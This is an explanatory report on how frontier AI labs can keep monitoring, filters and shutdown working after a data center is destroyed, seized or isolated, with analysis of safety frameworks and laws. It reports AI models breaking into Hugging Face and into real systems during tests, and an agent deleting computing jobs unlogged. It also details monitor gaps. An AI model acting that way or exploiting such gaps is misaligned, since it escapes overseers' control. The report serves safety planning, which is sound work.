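# Keeping AI safety procedures working when a data center is destroyed, seized or cut off

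## How a frontier lab can lose a site, and what that threatens

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. It trains and runs them in data centers full of accelerator chips, which are processors for the bulk arithmetic that AI models need. During training, thousands of these chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The lab then deploys the model by loading the weights onto chips that process customers' requests. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model.

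A lab runs safety functions, meaning anything that keeps the risks from its models down. These include monitoring, evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do), control of cryptographic keys and the means of shutting a model off. A safeguard is a safety function that acts on a deployed model's inputs, outputs or users, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Nearly all safety functions are software that needs machines, power and a network, and a lab can lose these within minutes at any one site. A site is one data center, or one campus of them, that can go down as a unit. The problem is how to arrange the safety functions so that they keep working after a site is lost, and so that the models never come back online without them. Very little published work addresses this problem directly. Most of what people know about losing data centers comes from ordinary cloud computing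 and, since March 2026, from war.

### The Gulf strikes

On 1 March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the US and Israel, drones hit data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS confirmed within about two days that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there. The strikes caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, and the water used to put out the fires caused more damage.

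AWS groups its data centers into regions and splits each region into availability zones. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that zones are separate data centers that back each other up in a local failure such as a fire or a power cut. A customer who spreads a service over several zones relies on failover, which moves work from a lost site to a surviving one. The strikes took out two of the UAE region's three zones and impaired one in Bahrain. AWS told customers to restore from remote backups and redirect their traffic to regions in Europe, the US or Asia Pacific.

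A second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took that whole region offline. On 15 September AWS gave up on data that existed only in one UAE zone or only in the Bahrain region, because it could no longer recover it, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and the region's shared infrastructure. Most customers had moved out by then by "restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible", according to AWS, as quoted by Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

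Spreading work over zones did not help because zones protect against accidents, which mostly happen one at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three zones has a 1% chance of a disabling accident in a given year, and that the accidents are independent. The chance of losing two or more zones in the same year is then about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03%. Adding a 1% yearly chance of a war in which someone attacks several zones in the region at once raises this to about 1%, more than thirty times higher, and a fourth zone nearby would hardly lower it. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS described the damage in Bahrain as beyond what it had designed its regional and multi-zone services to withstand.

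A copy in another region helped, but AWS leaves remote backups to the customer, and some customers could not legally make one. Christian points to banks, hospitals and government agencies whose data must stay in the country. They had to wait for the local data centers to come back online. If a country's law requires a frontier lab to keep user data there, the lab's safety monitoring logs for those users may also exist only at a site it could lose. This is an inference from what happened to the banks; nobody has reported such a case.

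### The Yandex strikes

In October 2026 the same thing happened to Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, which trains its own AI models. It offers language models and an AI assistant, Alice, alongside search, taxis and payments. Ukrainian drones hit its data center in Sasovo on the night of 7–8 October, the one in Kaluga the following night and the one in Vladimir on the night of 10–11 October. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Yandex has six data centers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Sasovo and Vladimir stopped operating, and Kaluga lost several modules.

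Failover is less dependable when an attacker can hit the surviving sites one after another. Any work that Yandex moved from Sasovo to Kaluga on 8 October might have lost that site too within a day, and Bahrain's second zone went down weeks after the first. The nearest surviving site is usually the fastest and cheapest place to move to, but it may also be the next target.

*Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (Meduza, 2026) reports that Yandex's three AI supercomputers were in two of the struck sites, with Chervonenkis and Lyapunov in Sasovo and Galushkin in Vladimir. Four specialists it cites were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged the company's computing capacity. They reasoned that Yandex cools its servers with outside air, which a fire fills with soot. Soot conducts electricity, so it causes short circuits when it settles on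 circuit boards with closely spaced traces.

On 26 October Yandex contradicted them. It said in a statement, covered by The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026), that all three machines were unharmed and had been moved to more secure locations, where they would resume training language models once back online. It is hard to know how far to trust this. Yandex had direct access to the machines, while the specialists were reasoning from a cooling design, but the company also had an interest in reassuring customers, and its statement was brief. If the company is right, the experts' best guess was wrong, and the state of its most important hardware was unclear to outsiders for more than two weeks.

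Yandex restored the services in stages. Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: большинство устройств с Алисой AI снова доступны* (2026) reported that most functions of the Alice chat, including text and image generation, worked again by 14 October, though some features of the home speakers remained unstable. On the same day the company's cloud arm announced that most of its AI services for businesses were back. Karymova (2026), in *Yandex Cloud*, lists among them Yandex's own models, several from the Chinese families DeepSeek and Qwen, a code interpreter, tools for tuning models on a customer's data, and the publishing of AI agents to messaging apps. Batch processing, automated workflows and models on dedicated servers were still down. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) reported that Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services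 by 29 October.

Data took longer to recover. In November Yandex said it had restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. The other 2.84% is permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups (ServerNews, *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен*, 2026). Yandex now turns backups on by default.

Yandex does not say in any of these notices what happened to its safeguards. As of early December 2026, nothing is public on whether the filters and monitoring around its models kept running, returned with the models or returned later. Nor has the company said whether it lost any weights or unfinished training runs. The closest thing to evidence is a reader's remark in the headline of Meduza's *Alice is still chugging along* (2026) that the assistant was "showing clear signs of a personality breakdown". The reader could have been describing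 the effects of a smaller substitute model or a missing supporting service, or could have been joking, and there is no way to tell which. Within a week of the first strike, customers could again run models, tune them and release agents built on them, but no outsider knows what checks were in place when they did.

### Other causes of sudden loss

War is probably not the most common way to lose a site. On 10 July 2024, about 60 data centers in northern Virginia dropped off the electricity grid almost at once after a fault on a high-voltage line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, reviewed the incident in 2025 and put the lost demand at about 1,500 megawatts. The centers' protective equipment had detected repeated dips in voltage and automatically switched to backup power. The backup supply worked, so this was a near miss for the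 computing and mainly a problem for the grid operator, who suddenly had too much power. The incident is a peacetime version of the Gulf problem because dozens of separate buildings shared one grid and similar settings, so they all reacted to one fault together.

Cable cuts usually do less harm, since operators can send traffic another way. When several cables in the Red Sea failed in September 2025, Microsoft warned its cloud customers of slower connections and rerouted their traffic. A site with few cables, or one whose alternative routes run through the same strait, is more exposed. In October 2026 Iran's security chief said that data centers and the subsea cables connecting them would be targets if the fighting resumed. *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports the threat and argues that AI infrastructure is vulnerable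 because data centers are large, immobile and slow to replace. This is most true of frontier sites. Stargate UAE, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI among its partners, was first planned as a ten-square-mile complex. Iran has threatened it by name, and the project is now reportedly under review.

Some strategists think attacks on AI projects could become a settled part of relations between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that a state with sole control of an AI far beyond human ability could dominate its rivals, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it got that far. They would start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and escalate, if necessary, to physical strikes on data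 centers. Because each state expects this of the others, none tries to gain dominance. The paper holds that states are already close to this position, much as nuclear powers found themselves in mutual deterrence.

The proposal works only if states can tell how far a rival's project has progressed, which is difficult when much of the progress is in software, and if the project is located where an attack can stop it. Even if the proposal is only partly right, it gives a lab's safety planners reason to worry. An attack would be most likely while the lab was training its most capable model, when losing its safety functions would be most dangerous, and covert sabotage would at first look like an ordinary fault. Recovery planning also conflicts with the proposal, because a project that can survive the loss of any site is harder to deter. A lab can reduce this conflict by making monitoring and shutdown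 survive an attack without making the training run survive it.

### Destruction, seizure and isolation

A lab's losses depend on what the site ran and stored. Besides customers' requests and data, a site may hold checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights and the other data needed to resume a training run. It may also hold part of the control plane, the systems that start, stop, configure and authorize work on the machines. A lab that loses its control plane may be unable to control working chips at other sites.

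What the loss threatens also depends on how the lab lost the site. Cases differ in whether the hardware still runs, who holds it, and whether the lab can monitor and command it.

| Kind of loss | Does the hardware run? | Who holds it? | Can the lab see and command it? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | No, or only in part | The lab or its cloud provider, if they can reach it | No | Safety functions that ran only there are gone |
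| Seizure | Probably | Someone else | No, or not reliably | Others run the model without safeguards |
| Isolation | Yes | The lab or its provider | No | The model keeps running and nobody supervises it |

Ordinary disaster planning concentrates on destruction, and the Gulf and Yandex strikes mostly fall into that category. If a site is seized, whoever takes it may also get the model weights (protecting them is a separate subject). Neither of the 2026 cases involved a seizure, but one is possible because of where labs now build. A host government, an invading army or an armed group could take over a campus intact, and would have good reason to avoid damaging it.

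A site usually becomes isolated because of a partition, a network break that leaves two or more groups of machines running but unable to reach each other. If users near the site can still reach the model, or if AI agents inside it are in the middle of long tasks, work continues while the monitoring center elsewhere receives no data. The danger can be easy to overlook because the site is undamaged and nobody has broken in. The lab needs to decide in advance how long a site may keep running while isolated.

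The kinds of loss in the table would be harder to tell apart in the first hour of a real incident. The fourth column is nearly the same in every row, and at first that is often all the lab has to go on. A destroyed site, a captured site and a healthy site behind a severed cable all go silent. The lab may have to act before it knows which has happened, and the right action differs. Revoking the site's access to other systems is urgent if an intruder controls it, but not if it has been destroyed. It is therefore prudent to treat silence as the worst kind of loss that fits the facts until someone the lab trusts has seen the machines.

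A site can also be lost in more than one way. A cut-off site can later burn or change hands. A burnt site can contain working equipment, as Yandex's did by the company's account, and someone then has to remove it and drive it elsewhere. AWS took six months to conclude that some of its data could not be recovered. During such a period, a lab could not be sure whether a copy of its weights still existed in the ruins.

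### How the task differs from ordinary disaster recovery

Disaster recovery is an old discipline that aims to restore service. Its plans set two targets. The recovery time objective is the longest that a function may be down. The recovery point objective is the most recent work or data, measured in time, that the organization may lose. With hourly backups, it can lose up to an hour of data. A good plan makes both targets as short as the business can afford. The Yandex customers without backups had, in effect, no recovery point for data on the destroyed machines.

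Those aims are sensible when a service is harmless and losing it would hurt people. The Yandex outage, for example, cut people off from their money and disrupted glucose monitoring services that people with diabetes rely on, as Meduza reported.

With a capable AI model, restoring service without safeguards can be worse than staying offline. A lab may have judged the model safe to release only because filters block help with weapons and staff watch for misuse. If the model returns after a disaster without those protections, the lab is offering a product it had decided not to offer. The outage had stopped dangerous uses along with useful ones, and now both resume while the lab's staff are busy with an emergency that anyone who reads the news knows about. For a weak chatbot that could not help anyone do serious harm, a few unfiltered hours would do less damage than a long outage, and a plan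 that treated every model as dangerous would be wasteful. The argument for staying offline applies to a lab's most capable models.

If the model comes back T<sub>m</sub> hours after the loss and a given safeguard comes back after T<sub>s</sub> hours, users have the model without that safeguard for max(0, T<sub>s</sub> − T<sub>m</sub>) hours. For example, if the model is up after 4 hours and the monitoring after 20, the gap is 16 hours. Ordinary recovery planning reduces T<sub>m</sub>, and if T<sub>s</sub> stays the same, each hour saved adds an hour to the gap. A safe plan needs T<sub>s</sub> to be no larger than T<sub>m</sub> for every safeguard the model requires. The model therefore can't safely return before the slowest of those safeguards, and money spent on making the model alone recover faster than that is wasted. This rule is deduced from the definitions, not taken from documented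 practice.

Similarly, a recovery point that is acceptable for customers' chats may be too old for safety data. Losing the last hour of chats annoys customers, but losing the last hour of monitoring logs may erase the only record of someone misusing the model, or of the model misbehaving, just before the site went down. Lists of banned accounts and recent evaluation results are small files by data center standards and cheap to copy far away, but they are easy to overlook because no paying customer asks for them.

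Rollback means returning to an earlier checkpoint or deployed version, and it is the standard remedy when the newest one is lost or suspect. It also removes any repairs made since that version. If the lab fixed a filter last week, last month's copy has the old filter, and the people who found the flaw may still remember how to exploit it. By the usual measures of disaster recovery, the rollback would have succeeded, because the service would be up and the model would answer correctly.

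A lab therefore needs a rule about which safeguards must be running before a model returns to service, and someone with the authority to keep it out of service until they are. The natural place to look for that rule is the lab's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

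## What published safety frameworks and laws require when a site is lost

The thresholds in a safety framework are mostly dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such capabilities, proposed these frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one by 2025.

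Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is still the latest version listed on the company's policy page, which Anthropic updated on 2 December 2026. OpenAI has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own standard for the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how it meets its legal duties. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

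Neither lab's framework has a rule for the loss of a data center, but several of their general commitments would still apply, and some would be more useful than others.

### Losing a site or a safeguard

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its protections against them. It promises to keep its practices in line with that description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in the next report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes automated monitoring of how the company uses its own models, along with classifiers that block some actions. A fire could knock out that monitoring for a weekend while internal work carried on. Anthropic would then have to disclose the lapse if it was noteworthy. But a report's cut-off date can be up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can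 come six months later, so a lapse just after the cut-off could go unpublished for about seven months.

Anthropic also promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes to its protections do not significantly raise the risk, but it expressly excludes temporary changes. The exclusion is reasonable for routine maintenance but less so for a disaster, when a lapse of a few days could affect every protection that ran at the lost site.

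The policy has a stronger provision for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic commits to "maintain or improve" protections that include automated filters at least as robust as its first generation of filters. On a strict reading, restoring such a model without its filters would immediately break the commitment. But Anthropic also promises equally robust measures "over time", which could mean only that the protections will not weaken from one year to the next. It is hard to say which reading Anthropic would adopt during an outage.

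OpenAI says its security program maintains the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of its critical assets". In security, availability means that something can be used when it is needed, so this commitment is relevant to losing a site. OpenAI's examples of critical assets are model weights, training data and customer data. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention filters, monitoring systems or lists of banned accounts. A lab could meet the goal by keeping good backups of its weights, which would help restore the model but not its safeguards.

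For each model it covers, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". After the Gulf and Yandex strikes, the loss of a site is hard to call unforeseeable. If OpenAI listed "the monitoring for this model is down" as such a condition, an existing procedure would cover a site loss that disabled monitoring. It may already have done so, but the framework does not reproduce the lists.

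### What would oblige a lab to pause

Anthropic once committed, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy also required the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Under those rules, a lab that lost its safeguards in a fire would have had to stop training and deploying such models until it had adequate safeguards again.

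In the version in force since February 2026, the duty to delay depends on competitors. It applies in two scenarios involving a "highly capable" model. This means, roughly, a model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first scenario, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their precautions or delay. Losing a site could destroy the basis for Anthropic's argument, so it could trigger a delay in either scenario. It would not require a delay in a close race against less careful rivals, although Anthropic says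 it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

Anthropic has delayed training a model without being required to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company was holding back the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But the company made that decision with no emergency under way, and a site loss leaves much less time to deliberate.

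Under OpenAI's framework, if a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it until it has added enough protection. This rule helps after a disaster only if restarting a model counts as deploying it. An engineer trying to end an outage would probably argue that the company approved the model months ago and is only turning it back on. A safety officer could make the better argument that the approval covered the model only together with its filters and monitoring. The framework does not settle the question, but OpenAI could do so by adding one sentence.

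OpenAI also requires protections during development for its most dangerous models. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability and so needed stronger safeguards. By then it had tightened its monitoring, after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The new system checks every token, or piece of text, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. The system had not been running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do.

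The announcement covered what happens when the monitor detects something but said little about what happens when the monitor is lost. If the monitoring is mandatory, the natural reading is that training should then stop. The controls OpenAI described in November have the same gap. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. The automatic stop needs a working monitor, and the halt needs the order to get through.

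The 2025 frameworks of the other large US labs also base their rules on what a model can do. Google DeepMind reviews a written safety argument before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. Meta committed to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe Meta could not otherwise prevent. xAI came closer to an emergency rule by reserving the right to temporarily shut a system down completely if letting it run would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. That could cover a model running without its safeguards, but xAI wrote that it "may" do this, so the framework doesn't require it to.

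### Restored and diverged checkpoints

After losing a site, a lab may have to resume training from an older checkpoint. After a network partition, separated groups of machines may each continue training, which leaves the lab with diverged checkpoints, or different versions of what was one model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions either case in its framework.

Reviews under published safety frameworks mostly respond to gains in capability. Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already publicly analyzed for risk. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on a leading model, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. An older checkpoint is usually no more capable than the one it replaces, so restoring it would usually trigger neither review, even if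 it lacked months of safety fixes. A checkpoint that has diverged from another copy is harder to judge because the two may have almost the same abilities but behave differently.

OpenAI allows for lighter tests when it has "reason to believe a model's risk profile may have materially changed". A rollback that undid safety training would fit that description, but OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run such tests.

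OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes a more promising rule. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate; the aviation and nuclear industries use them. OpenAI thinks labs should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing" any frontier reinforcement learning run. Resuming from a checkpoint after a disaster is continuing a run, so the rule would require this documentation before the restored model could be trained further. OpenAI presents these as early guidelines and has not yet made them a binding framework.

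### Whom the labs undertake to tell

Under its policy, Anthropic would mostly report incidents internally. Staff can report suspected breaches, and if a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly notify its board. It "may" also notify the public. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to tell a government about an incident, because the company handles legal requirements separately. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy California's law, covers how it responds to safety incidents.

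OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents. It determines whether the law requires it to report an incident and, if so, informs the authorities "within the required deadlines". It also considers whether other outreach is advisable. A lab can disclose more than the law requires, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six in September while introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems. Google DeepMind's 2025 text aimed more broadly to share information with governments if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. A model running without its safeguards might qualify if Google DeepMind judged that it posed such a risk.

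### Internal use and isolated networks

Labs use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Anthropic includes internal models in its Risk Reports if they pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models, and it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it is using such a model. OpenAI applies its governance framework to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. Its Preparedness Framework goes further and prominently includes the risk that a model used inside the company pursues goals of its own, according to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The critique also complains that the sections on safeguards "don't say anything about level of assurance", meaning how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A minimum uptime for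 the safeguards would be one part of that assurance.

Isolated networks get less attention. Anthropic considered using them to protect its own research, but in May 2026 it was "skeptical" that they would be feasible within one to two years. Its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions AI in government as a setting where sabotage could matter "down the line". Neither lab's framework explains how it would supervise a model on a customer's isolated network, such as a classified government system. A model there is much like one at a cut-off site, except that the separation is deliberate and permanent. The lab can't monitor it from outside, so every safeguard has to run on the network itself. Legal requirements are also more limited here, since the EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts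 with a federal contract.

### What the law counts as an incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

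- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

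The developer must report such an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Anthropic notes that the developer must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

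Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred. The bill the legislature first passed, in June 2025, defined an incident much more broadly. It covered theft of weights, unauthorized access to them and the "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls, even if nobody had been hurt, provided that the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. In amendments agreed with the governor, the legislature replaced this with a definition close to California's.

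The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for a model and its "physical infrastructure". This is the closest any of these laws comes to covering data centers, but the requirement is aimed at theft and tampering, and the Act sets no rule for getting safeguards running again.

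A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must send a first report within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The 5-day deadline expressly covers theft of model weights.

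### The three cases

The table applies each definition to three events in which the model has not yet hurt anyone: a strike destroys a site whose weights were encrypted, armed men take a site intact and can use its weights, and a network break cuts off a site that keeps serving nearby users. The answers are interpretations of the texts, since no court or regulator has ruled on such a case.

| Definition | Destroyed, weights encrypted | Seized, weights usable | Cut off, still serving |
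|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force; 15 days) | No | No, until the access results in injury or death | No, until loss of control causes injury or death |
| New York RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027; 72 hours) | No | No, as in California | No, as in California |
| RAISE Act as first passed (never took effect) | No | Yes, if it shows a greater risk of critical harm | Perhaps, as a failure of controls |
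| EU AI Act (in force; no fixed number of days) | Only if the outage causes serious harm | Only if serious harm follows | Only if serious harm follows |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary; 5 days for a breach) | Probably not | Probably yes, as a security breach | Probably not |

The first column is mostly reassuring. If a building burns down and the weights are unreadable, it is a disaster for the lab, but the model poses no direct danger to the public. The EU definition could still cover the loss if, for example, a hospital depended on the model and patients were seriously harmed when it stopped.

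The results for a seizure are harder to defend, because under SB 53 a lab would have no duty to tell California that a hostile group held a working copy of a frontier model until someone was hurt. The 24-hour rule does not help, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. It would be hard to argue that guards killed in the assault satisfy the injury condition, since the injury must result from access to the weights, and here the injury came first. The Code of Practice does better. It would probably cover a seizure even if nobody removed the weights from the building, because its category is broader than theft.

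For the cut-off site the difficulty is what "loss of control" means, since SB 53 does not define it. In its own framework OpenAI describes the risk as arising from "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that is exactly the situation of a lab whose cable has been cut. But OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers rate how autonomous and deceptive a model is, and take no account of whether a command can reach it. Even on the broad reading, SB 53 would require a report only after an injury. (SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required labs to be able to shut their models down fully.)

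Reporting deadlines generally run from when the lab discovers or determines what happened, but a lab that hears nothing from a site may not know for weeks whether anyone has taken the weights. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by starting the clock at a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved, and the first version of the RAISE Act also started it at a reasonable belief. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a lab that investigates slowly reports later without breaking the rule.

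These gaps may spread. In a June 2026 proposal for US legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with California's definition. This would keep the rules uniform, and requiring actual harm spares regulators many minor reports. But the seizure of a frontier model is not a minor event, and a legislature could add it to the list of reportable incidents without changing the other entries.

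### Whether continuity belongs in these texts

Labs and legislators have reasonable grounds for leaving site loss out. Business continuity plans already cover keeping services running through a disaster, and the people who write them know far more about it than AI policy staff do. The NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law, requires data center and cloud operators to plan for backups, disaster recovery and crisis management, and to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Publishing the details in a safety framework could also help attackers, for example by revealing which building runs the monitoring. Anthropic leaves parts of its safety roadmap out of the published version, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections.

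Continuity plans can give safety monitoring too low a priority. Planners usually start with a business impact analysis, which estimates what the organization loses for each hour that a function is down. If a model earns $1 million an hour and the system that monitors it for misuse earns nothing, an analysis based on revenue and uptime puts the model first and the monitoring near the bottom. NIS2 has the same bias because it focuses on whether the service is secure and available.

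A competent analysis would also count legal breaches and harm to the public, which would correct the ranking. But someone would still need to tell the planners that running this model without that filter is unacceptable, and making that decision is the purpose of a safety framework. The framework should state that a model above a given threshold doesn't serve anyone unless its required safeguards are working, and a confidential continuity plan should set out how to meet that rule.

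Such a rule would have legal force in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The public has good reason to want a rule that can be enforced, though the risk of penalties is a fairly good reason for a lab's lawyers to advise against writing one. A lab that adopted the rule would also have to know which safeguards each model requires and where each safeguard runs.

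## Finding which safety functions depend on which site

Business impact analysis can help show which safety functions depend on which site. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the method in SP 800-34, its contingency planning guide for federal computer systems. In a bulletin on the revised guide, NIST (2010) points to a template that organizations can fill in. The planner lists the organization's processes and estimates the damage from losing each one. The planner then traces the equipment, software, data and people that each process needs, and ranks those resources in the order the organization should restore them.

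The template lets the planner choose which kinds of damage to count. In its example, the process is paying a vendor's invoice and the damage is cost, with an outage rated severe if overtime, temporary staff and fees exceed $1 million. A lab has to add a category for the harm that users, or the model itself, could do while a misuse filter is off. Federal agencies already rate their systems low, moderate or high by how much harm losing them would do, and NIST's 2010 revision tied the analysis to those ratings. A lab could take its ratings from its safety framework, and rate a filter high if the lab would not have released the model without it.

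The guide also defines a maximum tolerable downtime, the longest disruption of a process that the organization will accept. The recovery time objective for a system that supports that process usually has to be shorter, because work piles up during an outage and takes time to clear. Suppose a monitor can read a lab's logs 1.5 times as fast as the lab produces them. After an outage of D hours, it needs D / (1.5 − 1) = 2D hours to catch up, so monitoring is behind for 3D hours. If the lab will accept monitoring being behind for up to 36 hours, the monitor must be running again within 12 hours.

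The systems a safety function depends on have to be restored before the function itself. If the monitor must be running within 12 hours and takes 2 hours to start once it has logs to read, the log store must be back within 10 hours. Working backward from each deadline gives the order of recovery, and often puts a routine supporting system first.

### What belongs on the list

A frontier lab has at least eight safety functions to list. Filters check what users send and what the model returns. Account enforcement bans users who break the rules and keeps them out. An offline monitor reviews records of use after the fact, including use by the lab's own staff, and a log store keeps those records. An evaluation suite tests models, and a key service releases the cryptographic keys that decrypt their weights. Shutdown commands stop a model. Staff access, which includes logins and door badges, lets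 people use the other seven.

The offline monitor alone can have many parts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by ai.rud.is, describes a system set out in an appendix to Anthropic's report. Two monitors built on Claude models check samples of internal traffic, ranging from all of some agents' output to a tiny fraction of miscellaneous use. A second stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers. Such a system needs stored records, chips for the monitoring models, the second stage, and researchers who can log in. These may be in different buildings, and losing any of them stops the reviews.

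A blocking check usually depends less on other sites. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a testing environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. If the classifier runs at the same site as the agent, the first two steps can work without an outside connection, and only the alert needs one.

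Some checks on customers' conversations can also run wherever the model runs. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe having Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. The conversation is already in the chips' memory, so the check takes little extra compute. On Claude Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These flags are only preliminary findings, and a site with 10 million harmless conversations a day would produce about 100,000 false flags daily, which a person or another system would still have to sort.

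The log store is easy to undervalue because people notice it is missing only when they need to look something up. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, it found a fourth in transcripts from January that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. If a fire that spring had destroyed the only copy of the January transcripts, the search would have missed the fourth incident, and Anthropic could not have known that its results were incomplete.

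The Risk Report also describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs while Anthropic was not logging its activity. According to ai.rud.is, the deletion was how Anthropic found out. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### An example lab

An invented lab can serve as the example. It has 100,000 chips at three sites:

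- Site A has 60,000 chips and runs training, the main log store and the offline monitor.
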